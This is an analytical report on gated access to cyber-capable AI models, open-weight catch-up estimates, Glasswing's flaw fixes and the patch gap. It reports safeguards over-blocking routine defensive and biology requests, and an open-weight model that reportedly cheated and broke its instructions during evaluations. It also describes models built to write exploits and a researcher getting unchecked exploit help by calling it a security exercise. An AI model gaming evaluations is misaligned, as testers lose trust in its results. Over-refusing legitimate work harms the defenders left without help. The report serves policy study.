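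Outsiders couldn't tell how the government made its decisions in the June process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. For ordinary licenses, the State, Defense and Energy departments have a say. Kessler said the decision followed the government's own risk assessment, and that another part of the Commerce Department handled such assessments. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

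Other critics saw the order as a punishment. Kahn recounts that the administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so hostility toward Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The government still treated OpenAI more gently, since it didn't make the company withdraw a model people were already using.

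Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Girnus argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually agree. This is partly true, because Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos by describing the harm it could do. But the alternative, releasing a dangerous model while saying less about the danger, would have been worse for the public.

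Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a process with clear rules and technical evidence. The main alternative in place was a voluntary arrangement under an executive order of June 2. Developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Asked whether the next developer could be made to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models. A company that can expect an export order if it declines may not see the arrangement as entirely voluntary.

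In April, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted to grant access through clear, objective criteria and automated checks rather than arbitrary choices. But ten weeks later, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and soon opened the model to everyone, but until then a defender outside the group couldn't qualify by meeting published criteria.

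### Whom the rules exclude

Access for users outside the United States depends on American policy as well as the companies' rules. In September, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organizations while it worked with the government to expand access. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. A security team in Berlin could follow every rule and still lose access because of a dispute it had no part in.

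OpenAI has extended Daybreak abroad partly through governments. On September 23 it announced that it would offer Ukraine's government access to help protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, says NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a month. These agreements help public agencies with powerful allies, but not an independent researcher in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak.

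Programs may also exclude people with accepted identity documents because of where they live. In 2025 OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries for its organization check, but Daybreak isn't available in every region.

Others live in a supported country but don't have the right document. Their only passport may have expired, for example, or they may carry only a digital driver's license. Applicants to Anthropic's program may also need a phone with a camera. A refugee may find it easier to verify with OpenAI, which accepts residence permits. Anthropic's incomplete list of example documents for its security program doesn't include these permits. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing a full list of accepted documents for each country and offering another way to verify for people who can't get any of them.

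Independent researchers have gained access to defensive help but lost some access to offensive help. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers them, but neither company accepts applications from individuals for its main offensive tier. Employers can supervise their staff and have more to lose from misuse, but this rule excludes respected researchers who work alone and can admit less careful ones at approved companies.

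Cost also excludes some people. Anthropic doesn't offer its security program on the Free plan, so a volunteer who maintains widely used software has to buy a subscription before applying. Requiring a paid account makes mass sign-ups more expensive, but the ID check already helps prevent them. Anthropic could waive the fee for maintainers of important projects once they have verified their identity.

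Small companies can apply, but they have more trouble showing that they qualify. A new penetration-testing firm can't yet show that it has been registered for a year or provide a recent client reference, and it may need the model to win its first clients. Established rivals can get approval sooner and use the model to do the same work faster. Axios observed in June that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Even if AI companies mean only to judge which security firms are safe, their decisions therefore influence which ones succeed.

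In September, OpenAI announced its largest response to such gaps, a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and technical help. The program gives priority to organizations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and includes open-source maintainers. OpenAI also listed more than 35 products and services from partners that use its security models, so a small company can benefit without its own security team.

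The money goes first to American organizations, and OpenAI aims for them to use it within six months. New testing firms aren't on the priority list. It is too early to know how much of the billion defenders will use, or whether, once the subsidy ends, a utility with two technicians can keep up with the flaws the model finds.

### The complaints about Fable 5

The largest group affected by these restrictions may be people who never applied to a program. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent many ordinary requests to a weaker model. CSO reported that this happened to Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization. His rerouted requests were for routine defensive work in incident response, attack detection and basic digital forensics.

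Others had similar experiences. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the security and biology filters as quite sensitive, based on examples users were posting online. It said the filters could frustrate users, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. In biology, The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described sessions that stopped partway through a task and a running joke that Fable wouldn't explain where babies come from. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

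Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is compatible with Lee's experience, because an average across all users, most of whom never ask about security, can't show how well the model serves a small profession. If incident responders accounted for 200 of every 10,000 sessions, and the safeguards interrupted all 200 and no others, the average would be only 2%, but every incident responder would find the model useless for that work.

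Anthropic responded to the complaints in three ways:

| Complaint | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards rerouted routine defensive work | From October 6, individuals and organizations could apply for Defense Access to Mythos | Applicants need an ID and a paid plan, and some allowed work still gets blocked |
| Security safeguards interrupted coding | About 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code with Fable 5.1, from September 1 | Penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs still go to Opus |
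| Safeguards rerouted everyday biology questions | About 85% less rerouting after an update on August 7 | Professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to Opus |

Defense Access is the best option for someone in Lee's position because it covers incident response and attack detection, but it became available four months after the complaint. Until then, even an approved member of Anthropic's security program couldn't have gotten the strongest model's help with this work through that program.

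The 60% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic describes it in one place as a cut in false positives and in another as a cut in interventions, which include requests that the safeguards were right to block. Part of the improvement also came from a rule change, since Fable 5 deliberately blocked searches for software flaws and Fable 5.1 allows them. That change helps defenders, but it doesn't mean that the classifier became 60% better at recognizing harmless requests. The starting point matters too, because Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5, which had become stricter in July after the government's order. Anthropic's system card confirms that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

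Even an exact percentage reduction doesn't show how many legitimate requests the model still blocks. If Fable 5 had blocked 500 of every 1,000 legitimate security requests, a 60% reduction would leave 200 blocked. If it had blocked 50, 20 would still be blocked. Anthropic's figure is consistent with both cases, but a security team would find the model nearly unusable in the first case and might hardly notice the blocked requests in the second.

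Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which allows a rough estimate of how many are still affected. If "almost all" means 95%, an 85% cut would leave about one in seven biology requests going to a weaker model, assuming people kept asking the same mix of questions. In September, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a cut for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, up to one in seven of these questions might still trigger the safeguard, and the figure doesn't cover a virologist's requests.

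Fable 5.1's security safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model. A programmer without approval who kept running into blocks in September could therefore have been blocked less often on Opus 5.

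## Measuring how soon open-weight models catch up

An identity check can restrict an ability only while no open-weight model has it. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about two to seven months, partly because they cover different abilities and partly because people count the months differently.

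### Calculating a lag

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones, a tester finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test and counts the days between the two release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on September 1, 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days.

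By December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, although neither model had changed. The 64-day figure was Kimi's lag on the day people could first download it, while the 93-day figure was the lag for open-weight models as a group a month later, when none had yet surpassed Kimi. A lag counted up to the present grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. This matters for identity checks because a restricted model often comes before the public one. Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and released the public Fable 5 on June 9. If an open-weight model matched both on the same day, its lag would be 63 days longer if counted from Mythos Preview. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores even earlier with private models.

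The result can also depend on how close a score has to be to count as a match. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed frontier. That points to a closed model from May, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* used different tests and found no match for GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months later. It counted DeepSeek V3 as a match even though the model scored slightly below GPT-4o.

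### How the choice of test changes the answer

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in computer security than in overall ability. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model with open weights on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its computer security ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

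Public tests can make open-weight models look closer to catching up than they are. A developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model then does better on that test than on new problems. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of about four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones.

CAISI also found a larger gap on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for a gap, so training on public questions may not fully explain the difference. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and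 Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below even Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

A test that is too easy hides the lag. On a set of high-school competition math problems, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, so a comparison based on that test alone would put the open-weight model ahead. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. A company deciding whether to keep an access check on exploit development should therefore look at tests of that capability.

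### The AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released.

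AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as finding flaws in software or taking apart a compiled program. Eighteen require only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 require more. AISI allowed five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though the evidence is weak at the hardest level, which had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

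The models then attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. It therefore lagged by at least seven months on that test, so AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

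AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have narrowed, but two models are not much evidence of a trend.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

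Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help with a short task that the model sometimes solves, but much less with a long attack if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't adjust its setup to maximize their performance. But its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

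GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, but in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The most important limit of AISI's result is that, as AISI warns, it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. They could take longer than seven months to do so, or less than four.

### Why later estimates differ

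Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI on October 16, 2026, estimates the gap in security using scores on Epoch's security index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a shorter average lag for general ability, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. In Epoch's figures, open-weight models are further behind in security than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so a company can't assume that dangerous abilities always reach open-weight models later than ordinary ones.

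| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
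| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

Raschka's estimate of about three months is much shorter than Epoch's estimate for security, but the two cover different models and different abilities. Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to the frontier in general ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. Its three-month lag therefore can't be used to predict when attackers will get a better hacking tool.

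A model's country of origin also matters if a customer or government will accept only American models. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3, about three months further behind than Kimi.

Even estimates of general ability depend on which index the tester uses. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Artificial Analysis' main index gave Kimi 55 points, two more than Fable 5.1. On the firm's index for comparing models over time, which Raschka used, Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's level. The lag would have been shorter on the main index, because only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi there.

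The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an error range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Some errors probably affect all the models alike and cancel out in a comparison, but the scores are still not precise enough to support a lag stated to the day.

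### SaferAI's evaluation and the evidence on biology

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in security and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test on it.

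This makes it hard to compare the two models' abilities in security, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. CAISI reduced this problem by turning off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured their abilities, but it left in place the refusals they had learned in training.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, but none of the ten exploit development tasks without such a purpose. Its safeguards therefore depended heavily on what the user said about the purpose, which is the weakness that identity checks are meant to address.

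The evidence on biology is much weaker than the evidence on security. "A few months" doesn't identify a closed model that GLM-5.2 matched, so nobody can turn it into a date. AISI studied only security and says its results support no conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more often and in more detail than the American models. But CAISI measured how often it complied and how much detail it gave without checking accuracy, so a detailed answer that would fail in a laboratory could still score highly.

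CAISI's general science tests don't fill this gap. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Those scores are weak evidence of whether either model could help someone grow a virus, which also requires practical skill. A company with a biology program should therefore treat the lag in biology as unknown instead of using the figure for security.

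### When open-weight models matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview can be used to test these estimates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirms that the model was announced on April 7. Under Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between October 7 and November 7. Under AISI's wider range, a match could come as early as August 7.

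Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, reached one milestone sooner. In July it completed The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. A newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

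Kimi K3 was also much weaker at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome in the test. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but didn't match Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 has a better claim to have caught up. On August 14, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights under the permissive MIT license after safety tests with vetted partners. A release around August 28 would have come less than five months after Mythos Preview and more than a month before the predicted window.

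In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", based on GLM-5.3's strong ability to build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but it also had to admit that the competitor had caught up with a model it once considered too risky to release.

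Outside tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.2 couldn't solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks. In separate evaluations it broke its instructions, so testers need to check how it reached an answer before giving it credit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox.

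Epoch's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's if the lag is counted back from the date of Epoch's article, not from GLM-5.3's release in August. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Those models would date from late March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would then have been about five months behind at its release, which fits both Anthropic's account and AISI's range. Counting back from August makes the estimates appear to conflict, because it matches GLM-5.3 to closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

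An open-weight model with roughly Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits probably appeared in late August, though "roughly" is a looser standard than equal scores on the same tests. If so, the predicted window was late because it treated a lag counted up to October as the lag at release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within the window, on November 4, but had reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

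Closed models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their security safeguards off, completed Zero Energy, a harder simulated attack, in every finished run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra was out by late October, so if the lag remains between four and seven months, an open-weight model should be able to complete Zero Energy by late May 2027.

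## What a gate protects once open models are close behind

From late August 2026, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits roughly as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Vetting Mythos users could no longer keep that level of ability away from criminals. The value of the restriction depends on how defenders used the months before August. Any case for keeping such restrictions now has to rest on what a hosted model still offers that a downloaded one doesn't.

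### Uren's argument that gates are becoming moot

In June, two months before that release, Uren argued that the debate over restricting Mythos no longer mattered. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that nobody could still limit strong hacking tools to well-meaning users.

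Uren thinks routine hacking no longer needs the best models. By June, the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case could have automated the same work with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer. The safeguards on such models don't work well and are easy to remove.

Uren conceded that criminals couldn't just ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that the models mainly sped up experts' work. But Uren wanted governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies.

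In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that even a weaker model could transform the criminal economy by helping with many tasks on a machine where nobody can monitor its use. Most of that economy, in Saxe's view, isn't limited by any single task. If Saxe is right, a gate on exploit development restricts a step that many criminals can skip.

Gates also keep out some defenders. When Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but its argument has some basis. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face staff couldn't use frontier models while responding to a break-in, and used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend the company.

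### Preparation time

The main counterargument, from AISI, is that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Until then, a gate also denies attackers the newest abilities. Uren may be right about routine hacking, but that doesn't refute either point, because both concern attacks that older models can't carry out.

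Temporary protection can also be worth having. In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations against criminal software services, although many of the services come back. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, and it had reappeared by October. Criminals still had to spend time and effort changing their tools. A gate that holds for five months may impose a similar burden. However, nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, whereas police can disrupt a service again, as they did with Bumblebee in 2025.

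The time available turned out to be short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on June 2, 2026, estimated that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, had one in 12 weeks. It published GLM-5.3's weights on August 25, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That was 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

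Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, Axios reported. This gate lasted 11 days. In Anthropic's experience, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so Z.ai's partners had too little time for a typical repair.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing is the main test of whether defenders can use preparation time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners on April 7. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations at the same time. In June it added roughly 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to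 meet security requirements before getting the model.

Anthropic estimated that, for most of these participants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fix by one of them can therefore protect far more people than its own staff and customers. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and the about 200 participating organizations are at most one in a thousand of those.

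Participants found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic reported that its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview turned up 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model estimated were serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated, so it had overrated the severity of about 31% of the real flaws.

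Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic also said that it was early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and that it might be missing patches released without an announcement. The two-week average for a repair probably understates how long repairs take, because it excludes flaws that haven't been fixed yet.

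The security company VulnCheck has tracked the open-source work since then through Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 in November, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between.

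| Date in 2026 | What the figures cover | Flaws | Marked or known as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 (Anthropic) | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 |
| September 8 (Garrity) | All open-source findings, including unconfirmed ones | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 9 (VulnCheck) | All open-source findings, including unconfirmed ones | 37,966 | 217 |

The November repair rate of 0.6% counts flaws that maintainers hadn't been told about. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of its findings public by then, and the 217 fixes are about 3% of those. This is a fairer measure of maintainers' work, but it is still very low, and it has fallen from about 7% in September, when 2,736 findings were public.

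Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. Both figures could be right, because a real bug isn't always a security flaw, but the maintainers still had to read all 34 reports.

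Early access achieved far more than the 217 fixes that Poireault (2026) presented as the result of the whole project in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

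By October, participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). To judge the project, outsiders would need to know how many of these flaws participants repaired before August 25 and how many of those repairs reached users.

The available evidence suggests that the head start worked well for organizations that own their code and employ people to fix it, and poorly for volunteer projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in beta, its business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7. Anyone could use that model, so its quality doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic says these customers were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

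Organizations that joined later also had less time. The June group had at most 12 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Members of Anthropic's security program didn't get Mythos until October 6, six weeks after that release. They received a newer Mythos than the one GLM-5.3 had roughly matched, so they still had an advantage over attackers using GLM-5.3. But they never had access to Mythos Preview while attackers lacked a comparable model.

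### From a fix to an updated machine

Finding a flaw early protects people only after the developer has written and released a fix and users have installed it. Each step takes time, and AI has sped up finding flaws much more than installing fixes. In October, Microsoft patched a record 1,413 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). A hospital's IT department may have to test many of those patches before installing them on machines that its doctors depend on.

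A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this interval, known as the patch gap.

GLM-5.3 took the role of an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. It had up to 48 hours per version of Firefox and only information that was public when that version came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a Firefox user merely visited a web page the model had made, the attacker could read files on that person's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

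That price doesn't include preparation. The Firefox project cost more than $100,000, partly because the researchers had to build a realistic offline environment. A criminal might not need one, but would probably also spend money on failed attempts before reaching $1,000 per attack. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success, so the result doesn't apply to all software.

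The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so reading a patch was not enough by itself. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, whose October 27 fix made later attacks harder.

No safeguard stopped the work, at Z.ai or at the other companies the researchers used to run the model. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could have done. If they had used a hosted model with an identity gate, the company could at least have asked who they were.

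Before GLM-5.3, an attacker needed either much more expertise or a restricted model to do this. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards turned off. So restricting Mythos Preview denied attackers something useful for a few months. But people with open-weight models can now use many of the patches that defenders wrote in those months to find vulnerabilities in machines that haven't installed them.

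Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and that they ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after an update, and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users could still be exposed for about four days before the next update. The researchers don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

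Other developers now have less time to fix bugs before the details become public. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's bug-hunting team will shorten its deadline to 30 days in 2028. A deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but disclosure leaves users worse off if the product hasn't been fixed.

### Comparing the lag with the repair time

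A gate protects those who can install a fix before open-weight models catch up. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they get a restricted model, and attackers can't find it until an open-weight model is as capable. The period of exposure is then the time it takes to fix every machine, minus the lag between the two models. If the lag is longer than the time needed for the fixes, there is no exposure.

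| Invented example | Six-month lag | 20-week lag, as with GLM-5.3 | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine has the fix after two months | Covered, with four months to spare | Covered, with about two and a half months to spare | Covered, with one month to spare |
| Owners update the equipment once a year | Exposed for up to six months | Exposed for up to about seven and a half months | Exposed for up to nine months |

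The yearly figures apply to equipment whose owner has just missed an update. The same machine is covered if its next update is due in a month. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives older security cameras, door-access panels and building heating systems as examples of equipment that owners rarely patch and sometimes don't know they have.

But defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. With a six-month lag, a flaw that takes two months to repair is fixed in time only if somebody finds it in the first four months. An organization that joined Glasswing on June 2 would have had to find the same flaw within about three weeks.

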